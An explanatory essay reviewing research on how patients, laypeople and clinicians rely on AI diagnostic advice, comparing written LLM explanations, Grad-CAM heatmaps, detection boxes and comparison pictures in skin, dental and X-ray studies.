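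People could also learn from experience that an AI was unreliable, but only if they found out when it had been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

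The mole experiment gave participants feedback on the practice questions but not on the 12 test images. Similarly, people who use an app at home may eventually learn whether a suspicious mole was cancer, but they rarely get confirmation that a mole the app cleared was harmless. They might therefore keep relying heavily on the app long after it has become less accurate, for instance because of a new phone camera.

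Current skin AI probably performs well above the break-even range on ordinary images. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which a modern model classified skin lesions better than doctors with less than three years of experience, but worse than experts with more than ten. Most laypeople would gain on average by following such a system, but they would still need a way to recognise when it fails.

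### Poor reasons and confident mistakes

To test whether readers discount bad explanations, Xu and colleagues had three dermatologists rate the heatmaps, comparison examples and written explanations for correctness and informativeness. An explanation counted as low quality if it scored below 3 out of 5 on either measure. Agreement among the dermatologists was only fair to moderate. The low-quality explanations were ordinary outputs that the dermatologists rated badly, although Digital Health Insights describes them as intentionally low quality.

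When the AI was right but its explanation was low-quality, written explanations improved accuracy by about 11 or 12 points more than heatmaps did and about 9 points more than comparison examples did. Both differences were significant, although the preprint gives smaller p-values in its main text than in its supplementary tables. When the explanations were high-quality, the three formats did about equally well.

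The researchers call this misplaced trust, but they measured a change in accuracy, which reflects reliance. Someone who follows a correct answer still decides correctly, even if its explanation is bad. The problem is that people seem not to have used the quality of the text as a warning. Zewe makes the stronger claim that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The estimates point in that direction, but the advantage of text over comparison examples was not significantly larger for low-quality explanations than for high-quality ones (p = 0.369).

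When the AI was wrong, the change in accuracy was 12.0 points worse with high-quality written explanations than with high-quality heatmaps (p = 0.033). An explanation can be rated highly even when the diagnosis is wrong, because the features it describes may really be visible. In one case, the network labelled a dysplastic nevus, a harmless mole with an unusual appearance, as melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the label with statements such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half." According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V's explanations rarely invented features, but often cited ones that were only partly present or unclear. A layperson who saw that such a text matched the photo might take this as confirmation of the diagnosis.

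When the AI was wrong, participants' confidence matched their accuracy less well with written explanations than with the other formats (p < 0.001). Zewe summarises this as people being more confident in their wrong answers. Across all images, however, confidence rose by 1.9 points both with written explanations and with the bare prediction. The harm was specific to cases where the AI was wrong, in which people's confidence became a poorer guide to whether they should seek a second opinion.

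### People who always followed the AI

Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave no correct final answer on the images where the AI was wrong. Before seeing any advice, these participants were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. With AI, the deferential group improved by about 9 points and the others by about 4, so the gap narrowed and was no longer significant. Zewe quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

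That conclusion is plausible, but part of the gap comes from how deference was defined. Each person saw only two wrong AI answers. Someone who misjudged both images on their own and then kept those answers would count as deferential without having deferred to the AI. Those two mistakes would also lower the person's starting accuracy. If the deferential group had started out 20 points less accurate than the others on those two images, that would account for 3.3 points of the 6.7-point gap. A fairer test would compare starting accuracy on only the other ten images.

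The share of deferential people was highest with written explanations, but not significantly so. It was 13.5 percentage points higher among people with experience of skin disease (p = 0.001), who may be among those most likely to use a skin app. Participants who rated the AI as more trustworthy and reliable were also more often deferential (p < 0.001), so stated trust and reliance were linked here, unlike in some of the cases described earlier.

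The order of advice may also matter, though the evidence for laypeople is only suggestive. When the AI's answer came first, the share of deferential laypeople was about 8 percentage points higher on average. All four formats showed a difference in this direction, but none was statistically significant (p-values between 0.067 and 0.170). Columbia DBMI quotes Xu describing the pattern as a form of automation bias.

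People who saw the AI's answer first barely revised their judgments after it disappeared, and their accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. Removing the advice evidently did not return them to the judgment they would have made alone. Their final accuracy was almost the same as that of people who decided before seeing the answer (a difference of 0.5 points, p = 0.650). Asking app users for their own assessment before showing the AI's result would therefore probably not reduce their accuracy, and it might make them less likely to follow the result automatically. Xu and colleagues recommend this order, though mainly for clinicians.

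### Doctors and medical students

The researchers ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who also saw 12 images and one of the four formats. Their task was much harder because they had to name up to three possible diagnoses in their own words. Most of the images showed one of four skin conditions that doctors often miss, and the rest were drawn from 30 other conditions. The AI was right on about 79% of the images they saw.

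Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. With AI, their accuracy rose by 21.5 points. It rose most with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least with written explanations (17.7 points). The order was reversed among laypeople, but the difference between these two formats was not significant in either group.

When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist bad advice because they check it against what they know, whereas laypeople may use the explanation to form an initial opinion.

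The doctors, however, had little accuracy to lose on the images that the AI got wrong. If they were right on about 11.5% of these images, following all of the AI's wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, which is less than laypeople lost with any format. The accuracy score also would not change if a doctor over-relied on the AI by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another. To measure resilience properly, researchers would need to count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

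The results for confidence are more persuasive because they do not depend on doctors losing correct answers. Doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08, p = 0.018). When the AI was wrong, their confidence also matched their accuracy better with written explanations than with the other formats. Written explanations had the opposite effect on laypeople. Doctors may have read the text critically and become less certain when it did not fit, although the two groups' different tasks could also have contributed to the difference.

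Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' test to 320 medical students, which allows a comparison of people with different training on the same task. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points higher among those who considered themselves less knowledgeable about skin disease (p = 0.005). These results support the idea that expertise protects people from deference. But the definition of deference is still a weakness, since students who know less will fail more of the images that the AI gets wrong, even if they ignore its advice.

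When the AI's answer came with a written explanation, showing it first raised the share of deferential doctors by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu calling this deference "particularly strong". After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the increase was 12.1 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.150).

Other studies cast doubt on whether medical training reliably protects against persuasive text. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested clinicians in a simulated decision-support task and found that written explanations led to severe over-reliance, although they could help when combined with heatmaps. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used the two measures of reliance introduced earlier. When physicians were initially wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting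 citation and 77% with one. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. The citations seem to have affected these physicians much as written explanations affected laypeople, though answers with citations may also have differed in other ways.

Explanations can also help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with 79.9% accuracy when they saw only the AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. This test is closer to the lay experiment than the primary care physicians' test was, because it was a melanoma task with a high starting accuracy. The result suggests that people who can evaluate an explanation may benefit from it.

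### Was it the fluent text?

Xu and colleagues attribute the influence of written explanations to how easy they are to read. People have to interpret a heatmap and make an effort to compare a set of pictures, while a text connects visible features to a conclusion and can create an illusion of understanding. They add that naming a feature may change what people see. For example, someone who has just read about an "irregular border" may find one in an ambiguous outline.

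Their experiment did not vary how fluent the text was, so it cannot confirm this account. The explanations were not flowing narratives either, since the researchers had asked GPT-4V for short bullet points. They had also told it to follow the ABCDE rule, which participants had learned in a tutorial just before the test as the way to recognise melanoma. The text may have convinced people because it seemed to apply that rule correctly. The heatmaps and comparison examples had no such connection to the tutorial.

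A study outside medicine provides better evidence that written arguments can change people's judgments even when the conclusion is poor. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of 200 answers to commonsense questions. Arguments written by language models shifted these ratings in either direction and could make people more favourable to implausible answers. Commonsense questions require no special training, so lack of expertise can't fully explain the effect. Arguments against an answer also worked, which suggests that an app could reduce the influence of a one-sided explanation by including arguments against its finding.

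GPT-4V had no opportunity to express doubt in the mole experiment, because the prompt included the instruction "Only list criteria that you are certain" and told the model to say nothing else. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made its tone more confident. A text that mentioned doubts might have led to less reliance. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which explanations tended to increase reliance and expressions of uncertainty tended to reduce it.

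However, a confident tone is probably not the main cause. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 online participants predicted people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. They saw either an AI prediction alone or one with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong predictions, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. More persuasive wording may have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but this result is exploratory. GPT-4V might therefore have increased reliance on the network even with a more neutral prompt.

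Written explanations do not always have this effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With the AI's answer alone, participants agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations by a language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right 60% of the time. People with explanations therefore did better than the AI alone, unlike the laypeople judging moles.

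The results probably differ because readers could check the AI's reasons more easily on the logic questions than on the moles. A logic question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so a reader may notice a step that does not follow. A layperson can see that a mole has an uneven edge but usually doesn't know how uneven a harmless mole's edge can be. In the mole experiment, GPT-4V also had to justify whatever label it received, so its text was a poor guide to whether the label was right. Even on the logic questions, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

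GPT-4V is now an old model. The researchers collected the lay data in spring 2024 and used its explanations without selecting or improving them. Newer models might describe moles more accurately and indicate uncertainty, or they might produce more convincing explanations for the same mistakes. In many current products, one model both gives the diagnosis and explains it, and users can ask follow-up questions. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer. If the same holds for skin images, the loss from a chatbot's wrong advice could be larger than in this experiment, which did not include conversations.

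As in the symptom-checker experiments, participants judged strangers' cases. Someone examining their own mole may know that it has grown or changed colour, which is the "E" in the ABCDE rule and can't be seen in a single photo. Knowing this could help them reject false reassurance. They would also usually be deciding whether to see a doctor, which doesn't require choosing between melanoma and nevus.

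Half of the test images showed melanomas, while the great majority of moles that people photograph at home are harmless. Most of an app's errors in home use would therefore be false alarms, even if it missed the same share of melanomas as in the study. Xu and colleagues do not report the effect of wrong advice separately for melanomas and harmless moles, so the 21.1-point loss with written explanations includes both people who would have made an unnecessary appointment and people who would have ignored a cancer.

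## Heatmaps and boxes drawn on the image

In the mole experiment, adding a heatmap to the AI's prediction made little difference to laypeople's accuracy, possibly because viewers want to know about the mole and a heatmap describes the network's calculation. A box from a detection system is more direct because it marks where the system reports a finding. However, both can look like a doctor's mark.

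### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM and related methods are the most common source of heatmaps in medical imaging, according to *Towards a Novel Measure of User Trust in XAI Systems* (2024). Grad-CAM works on networks that search an image for many small patterns they have learned. For each pattern, the network produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the image. The network then combines the feature maps into a score for each possible label, such as "melanoma".

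Grad-CAM starts from one of these scores and works backwards:

1. For every position in every feature map, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would rise or fall if the number there increased slightly.
2. It averages the gradients of each map to get one weight for that map.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results together.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero, so that only areas that raised the score remain.
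5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and turns the numbers into colours.

If *y* is the score, *A*ₖ(*i*) is the number at position *i* in feature map *k*, and each map has *N* positions, the weight of a map and the heat at a position are

*w*ₖ = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*)

heat(*i*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*))

An older method, CAM, worked only with certain network designs. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) explains that Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients, so developers don't have to modify the network.

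Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four positions, and Grad-CAM starts from the melanoma score. The gradients for map A are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is their average, 0.5. Those for map B are −0.1, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.1, so its weight is −0.2.

| Quarter of the image | Map A | Map B | 0.5 × A − 0.2 × B | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
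| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Lower left | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lower right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The upper left quarter turns red, the lower left gets a faint tint and the right half stays clear. The right half influenced the network because it contained evidence against melanoma, but it now looks the same as an area with no influence.

Software usually rescales each heatmap so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. If all the numbers in maps A and B were ten times smaller, the maps would look the same, even though the network had found much weaker signs of melanoma. Each heatmap also applies to only one label. If an app labels an image "harmless" and shows the heatmap for that label, red marks the areas that counted towards "harmless".

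Real feature maps are coarse too. The chest X-ray network in *Fool Me Once?* produces 1,024 of them, each seven positions wide and seven high. On an X-ray that covers 35 cm of the body, one position represents a square 5 cm across. Enlarging the grid blurs these squares into smooth patches that look more precise than they are, and it can shift the colours away from the area that influenced the network.

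### What a box claims

Developers train a detector on images in which experts have marked the findings, and it learns to predict a position, a label and a confidence value for each box. A box labelled "caries" means that the detector has predicted decay inside it, which a dentist can check. A heatmap is harder to call wrong, because one that covers healthy gum may still accurately show what influenced the network. OralCam used boxes for some conditions and heatmaps for others, so its marks could not all be checked in the same way.

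Some programs colour a finding pixel by pixel, which is called segmentation. The result looks like a heatmap but, like a box, it shows where the program has located disease. Many dental programs mark findings on X-rays in colour. A patient who learns from one of these programs that red means decay could easily misread a Grad-CAM heatmap in a phone app.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate heatmaps and boxes on chest X-rays, using a scale from 1 to 5.

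| Quality | Box | Heatmap | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.67 | 2.73 | 3.24 |
| Complete | 2.91 | 2.03 | 1.85 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 3.36 | 2.06 | 2.64 |
| Usable in practice | 3.55 | 2.42 | 2.64 |

Participants rated heatmaps below no explanation at all on three of the four qualities. They liked a box best when it came with a written report, and rated that combination 4.18 for understandability.

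On average across formats, half of the participants trusted wrong AI diagnoses. Even with a box and a report, 32% of participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, but participants saw only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis per format, so a single difficult X-ray could explain the ranking of formats.

### How people can misread the colours

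Researchers have rarely asked laypeople what they think the colours on a medical heatmap mean, so the evidence for most misreadings comes from professionals or from how heatmaps work.

People may take red to mean severe disease, as they might on a pain chart or a danger map, but none of the studies described here observed this in laypeople. The colours are a design choice. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) used white for the strongest influence and black for none. The choice may affect even specialists. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* describes a test with 16 clinicians in which traditional colour schemes led to more accurate diagnoses on spinal X-rays.

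Better evidence, though again from professionals, suggests that people expect the coloured area to match the diseased area. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), health professionals assessed heatmaps for a muscle disease. One complained of "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest", and another expected the red area to be more symmetrical. These criticisms are fair if the network was relying on irrelevant tissue, but a coloured patch can also spread past the diseased muscle because the heatmap's grid is coarse. Laypeople probably have the same expectation, and they know less about where the disease should be.

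An unmarked area can look healthy. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, one participant asked for scales "for the healthy and disease segments", as if the colours ran from healthy to diseased. This is only one comment, and whether laypeople read unmarked areas this way is untested. The mistake would also matter for boxes and segmentation. *Artificial intelligence-produced radiographic enhancements in dental clinical care* reports that the dental program Overjet had a sensitivity of 72% for decay in the studies submitted to the US regulator. It therefore missed 28% of the decay, and those spots would be unmarked on the X-ray shown to the patient.

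The most serious misreading is to treat a well-placed heatmap as proof that the diagnosis is right. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) explains how even a dermatologist can do this. If the heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, the dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the network used it. The network may instead have reacted to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, similarly warns that a model can produce a convincing heatmap for a hip fracture while relying on things that merely tend to accompany one.

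Clinicians do make this mistake, as the chest X-ray experiment below shows, but the mole experiment found little evidence that heatmaps make wrong answers more convincing to laypeople.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a study outside medicine, found that non-experts predicted an image classifier's answers significantly better when they saw heatmaps. It still concluded that designers must help users realise that the classifier, unlike a person, does not work from the meaning of a picture. In another survey, *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), participants' accuracy was about 78% with Grad-CAM heatmaps, 75% with confidence scores and 34% with SHAP heatmaps. Even the best kind of heatmap had only a small advantage over confidence scores, and results from one kind may not apply to another.

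### Patients shown marked X-rays

The most direct evidence on patients comes from dentistry, but there is little of it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, a systematic review of 19 studies, found only one that tested how explanations affect human understanding. There is even less evidence on marked mammograms and other scans, partly because most of the studies that Kuppanda and colleagues reviewed involved hypothetical AI.

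In *Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* (2022), Kosan, Krois and colleagues asked 140 patients at a Berlin university clinic to imagine that a dentist was showing them their own X-ray. An orange arrow pointed to advanced decay, and the dentist recommended a filling for about €80. The patients then saw the same X-ray beside a copy in which a program had coloured the decay red. This time, the dentist added that he or she agreed with the program.

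Patients rated several statements from 1 to 5 after each version. Agreement with "I can see the disease (caries) on the radiograph" rose from 2.8 to 3.5, the only statistically significant increase. Trust in the dentist's decision went from 4.4 to 4.5, and understanding of the need for treatment from 4.3 to 4.4.

In the first ratings, patients strongly accepted that the decay needed treatment even though, on average, they didn't agree that they could see it. Their acceptance must have depended mostly on the dentist, which left little room for the colour to increase it. Even with the decay marked in red, the average answer on whether they could see it was only halfway between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree".

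The study's design may also explain part of the increase in seeing the decay. Everyone saw the arrow first, so the coloured version gave them a second look at the same X-ray. The researchers did not ask patients to point to the decay, which would have tested whether they could find it. Nearly half of the patients had a university degree, compared with 18.5% of the German population, and people with degrees gained more from the colour. Three of the six researchers had cofounded dentalXrai, the company behind the program.

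In the work that reported Overjet's sensitivity, Lyubov Slashcheva and colleagues also studied patients looking at their own X-rays. Staff at Apple Tree Dental, a non-profit provider in Minnesota, used Overjet's marks to explain findings to 25 patients. Twenty called the highlights "very helpful", and 92% planned to follow the treatment advice. One patient welcomed the colours because dentists' descriptions of "a little grey" were hard to follow.

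There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many patients would have accepted treatment after seeing an ordinary X-ray. The staff member who had just explained the findings also guided patients through the survey, which would have discouraged criticism. Slashcheva and colleagues recorded what patients planned to do, but not whether they did it. A family foundation had paid for the first year of the Overjet subscription. Apple Tree and a partner institute paid the researchers' salaries, and Overjet helped interpret the data.

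Before using the software, many staff expected it to make patients more willing to accept treatment, but a smaller share thought it did so about four months later. The figure fell from 74% to 26% among dental assistants, from 70% to 43% among dental therapists, from 50% to 14% among hygienists and from 37% to 28% among dentists. The groups were small and the two surveys had different numbers of respondents, but the fall in all four groups is some reason to doubt a large effect.

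Overjet (2026) is more confident in its advice to dentists, claiming that when patients can see a marked finding, the diagnosis "stops feeling like an opinion and starts feeling like a fact". If so, a false mark could feel like a fact too, and the patient might agree to an unnecessary filling. Neither dental study tested this, because neither deliberately showed patients a wrong mark.

Some patients want a reason for a mark as well as its location. *Barriers and Enablers for Artificial Intelligence in Dental Diagnostics* reports interviews with five patients. One was prepared for the program to make mistakes and wanted it to add a reason: "Because of this thing I marked it that way." Such a reason would give the patient something to ask the dentist about, but a wrong mark could also come with a plausible reason.

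### What trained readers can do with a heatmap

The clearest evidence that heatmaps can expose mistakes comes from *Fool Me Once?*, in which Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI's suggestion, such as "pneumonia": 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

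When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Yet they preferred the text and ranked the heatmap version last, below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same network made all the predictions. Their low opinion of the heatmaps may partly explain why the AI's errors misled them less in that version, since people who doubt a system are more likely to look at the X-ray for themselves.

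Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was. When the AI is wrong, a poor explanation can help by revealing the mistake. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and clinicians who saw the poor explanations were more likely to notice the error. When explanations were good where the AI was right and poor where it was wrong, heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, 4.5 points more than heatmaps alone did.

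Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when a good heatmap accompanied a wrong diagnosis or a poor heatmap accompanied a right one. Over all cases, the gains and losses cancelled out, and the four formats did not differ significantly. Even for trained readers, then, a heatmap helped only to the extent that its quality indicated whether the AI was right.

A heatmap's location can be a weak clue to whether the AI's verdict is correct. Rainey and colleagues showed AI results for X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders to 12 British reporting radiographers, who have extra training in writing diagnoses. On abnormal examinations, the radiographers disagreed with the heatmap's location 45.8% of the time and fully agreed with it only 22.2% of the time. But the AI's verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" matched their consensus on 26 of 30 examinations, so many of the heatmaps they rejected probably accompanied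 correct verdicts.

The radiographers' trust in the AI depended more on whether they agreed with its heatmap than on whether they agreed with its verdict. They may have trusted it too little, since it was usually right, but they could check the heatmap against an abnormality they had located themselves, which laypeople usually can't do.

Heatmaps often do little to improve specialists' accuracy. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), adding Grad-CAM heatmaps to an AI prediction improved neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of radiologists looking for air around a collapsed lung. The researchers also made artificial heatmaps from the true outline of the disease. Radiologists found these useful in only 63% of the cases that the AI had correctly detected, so poor placement can't be the only problem. Chanda and colleagues note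 that in an earlier large study of skin images, medical professionals mostly ignored the explanations.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026), ten radiologists received mock AI advice on how far a lung cancer had spread. Six preferred heatmaps to two more detailed kinds of explanation, because they could quickly check whether the AI had found the right lesions. But none changed their assessment after seeing a heatmap. A consultant radiologist had prepared the mock explanations from real reports, so these heatmaps were probably better than those an AI would produce.

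### People who cannot check the image

A layperson can catch only the most obvious errors of placement. They may notice that a box on a dental photo surrounds a reflection, or that the colour on a skin photo lies on a ruler beside the mole. These are good reasons to take another photo. But they can't tell whether the edge inside a red patch is typical of melanoma, which is what they consulted the app to find out. A heatmap in a sensible place doesn't answer that question, and an odd-looking one is weak evidence against the result, because the radiographers often rejected heatmaps from an AI that was usually right.

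Even people who cannot judge a finding can use a box to see which tooth or mole to watch and point out to a dentist or doctor, who can then check the claim. They should be able to hide the mark, since any overlay can cover what it is meant to show. One dentist at Apple Tree listed the ability to switch the marks on and off among the software's strengths.

There is less reason to show laypeople a Grad-CAM heatmap, because using it properly requires knowledge of both the disease and the method. Adding text is not a safe fix, although heatmaps with text worked best for the clinicians in *Fool Me Once?*, who could compare the text with the heatmap and both with the X-ray. Chanda and colleagues built a system that names the features behind a melanoma diagnosis and shows where they are. It raised dermatologists' confidence and trust, but laypeople could not check those features as a dermatologist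 can.

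## Comparison pictures in a skin-condition search tool

Comparison pictures require less medical knowledge than heatmaps, because anyone can judge whether two rashes look alike. The usefulness of that judgment depends on which pictures the app shows beside the user's own. Google has tested a search tool built around such pictures, first with people who had skin problems and then in a large online experiment.

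### Two ways to choose the pictures

An app can show textbook pictures of the conditions its model ranks as most likely. These pictures show how a condition typically looks, whether or not they resemble the user's photo. OralCam's example pictures also showed typical cases.

Alternatively, the app can look for pictures that resemble the user's photo and have the label that the model predicted. In the mole experiment, all the comparison pictures had the predicted diagnosis. A common way to measure resemblance is to have a network turn each picture into a long list of numbers that describe its visual features. The distance between pictures *a* and *b* is then

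distance(*a*, *b*) = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ)²)

The app ignores all pictures with other labels and shows those with the smallest distances.

Suppose a user photographs ringworm and the model wrongly labels it eczema. In the app's library, the closest ringworm picture is at a distance of 0.5 from the user's photo, and the three closest eczema pictures are at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1. The app shows the three eczema pictures but not the ringworm picture, which is a better match. The eczema pictures look like the user's rash because the app selected them for their similarity to it, so they seem to confirm the wrong label.

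Pictures chosen this way can't suggest another condition, because the model sets the label before the search begins. If that label is wrong, the user's only warning would be that even the closest pictures don't look like their skin. A large library will usually contain a similar picture, so the user will usually get no warning.

The same user could compare textbook pictures of several candidate conditions, such as ringworm and eczema, and reject the model's first choice. This works only if the right condition is among the candidates. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a meta-analysis, describes a test of the consumer app Aysa in India. The right condition was among the app's top three answers 86.1% of the time, but the app's sensitivity for malignant tumours was only 10%.

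### What alternatives changed in a test with birds

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested whether seeing pictures of other likely species helps people catch an AI's mistakes in identifying birds. They showed 60 laypeople a photo, the AI's answer and five comparison pictures, and asked whether the answer was right. For 33 people, all five pictures showed the species the AI had predicted. The other 27 saw the most similar picture from each of the five species the AI ranked as most likely. The AI had misclassified half of the photos in the pool.

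| | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | 91% | 80% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | 78% | 51% |
| Difference | 13 points | 29 points |

People who saw alternatives trusted the AI less in general, but they became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones more than doubled. None of the formats in the mole experiment clearly had this effect on laypeople.

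Showing alternatives raised overall accuracy from about 55% to 65%, but this gain depends on how often the AI was wrong. Alternatives raised accuracy by 27.0 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.2 points when the AI was right. If these effects stayed constant, the two methods would be equally accurate with an AI that was right about 71% of the time (27.0 / 38.2). The AI in the study was right on 88.6% of its full test set. At that rate, people would decide correctly about 83% of the time with pictures of the predicted species and 76% with alternatives.

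For a screening app, the alternatives might still be better, because doubting a correct all-clear usually does less harm than accepting a wrong one. But the experiment was small, and its participants came from the researchers' own university. Bird species also differ in visible markings, while two skin conditions can look the same in a photo.

Other research is less encouraging. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that examples, alone or combined with feature-based explanations, did not improve any form of reliance compared with the AI's advice alone. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), people predicted whether an image classifier would label a picture correctly. Seeing the pictures that the classifier treated as most similar improved their predictions, but there were signs that it also changed how they classified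 the picture themselves. Comparison pictures may therefore alter the judgment that users need to check the AI.

*Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) tested examples together with counter-examples, which are pictures with a different label from the predicted one. Trust generally rose after participants saw these pictures. When the researchers inserted a wrong answer, confidence did not fall significantly across the whole group, but among the medical experts it fell from about 78% to 64% on later questions. The experts were apparently better able to notice the mistake.

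### Google's randomised experiment

In April 2026, *JAMA Dermatology* published Google's "Consumer Understanding of Skin Concerns With an AI-Powered Informational Tool". Two of the researchers summarised it on Google's website in June (Sayres and Liu, 2026, *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*). The participants were 2,345 Americans who had looked for information about a skin concern in the past year. They saw real patients' photographs and short medical histories and imagined that each case was their own. According to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), they made 11,725 evaluations, or five per person.

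Google assigned participants at random to three groups:

- The control group researched the case with tools they already knew, such as a web search.
- The AI group saw a row of cards for three to seven conditions that a model had predicted. Each card had textbook pictures, and tapping it opened details of symptoms and treatments.
- The third group used the same screen, but the conditions came from a panel of dermatologists. The researchers called this the "Wizard of Oz" group, after the man behind the curtain, because people supplied what looked like the machine's answers.

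People gave a correct name for the condition in 8% of evaluations in the control group, 23% with the AI and 36% with the dermatologists' answers. The AI's improvement over the control group was about half that of the dermatologists' answers. The AI also made people more willing to name a condition, correct or not, which they did in 62% of evaluations, compared with 41% in the control group. Participants who saw the cards were more confident in their answers and more satisfied with their search.

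Because a correct answer required both a willingness to name a condition and the right name, subtraction gives the share of wrong names.

| Group | Correct name | Wrong name | No name | Correct among names given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own search | 8% | 33% | 59% | 19% |
| AI's candidates | 23% | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| Dermatologists' candidates | 36% | 26% | 38% | 59% |

The AI's cards made the condition names people gave about twice as likely to be right. They also increased the share of evaluations that ended in a wrong name, from 33% to 39%, because many more people gave a name. A wrong name could be worse than none, because someone might read about the wrong treatment without realizing that the question was still open.

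The second and third groups used the same screen, so the conditions on the cards must explain the difference in wrong names (39% against 26%). This suggests that people often followed the AI's mistakes. A more direct test would compare cases where the AI's cards included the right condition with cases where they didn't.

The experiment also can't show how much the pictures contributed, because the cards combined pictures, names and text, and no group saw the same candidates without pictures. The control group also had to describe a rash in words before searching, a step the tool removed.

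### Why correct candidates were not enough

Even with the dermatologists' answers on the screen, people failed to name the condition correctly in 64% of evaluations. In 38% of evaluations they gave no name, which may have been a sensible response to an unfamiliar rash. In the other 26% they gave a wrong name, which is harder to explain.

Sayres and Liu counted a name as correct if it matched the dermatologists' list, allowing for variations in wording. If any condition on the list counted, people could have given a correct name by copying any card. Those who gave wrong names must have ignored or misunderstood the cards, and the designers would need to make the cards clearer. If only the leading diagnosis counted, many people may have read the cards properly but chosen the wrong one when comparing pictures. The designers would then need better pictures or a better way to choose between them.

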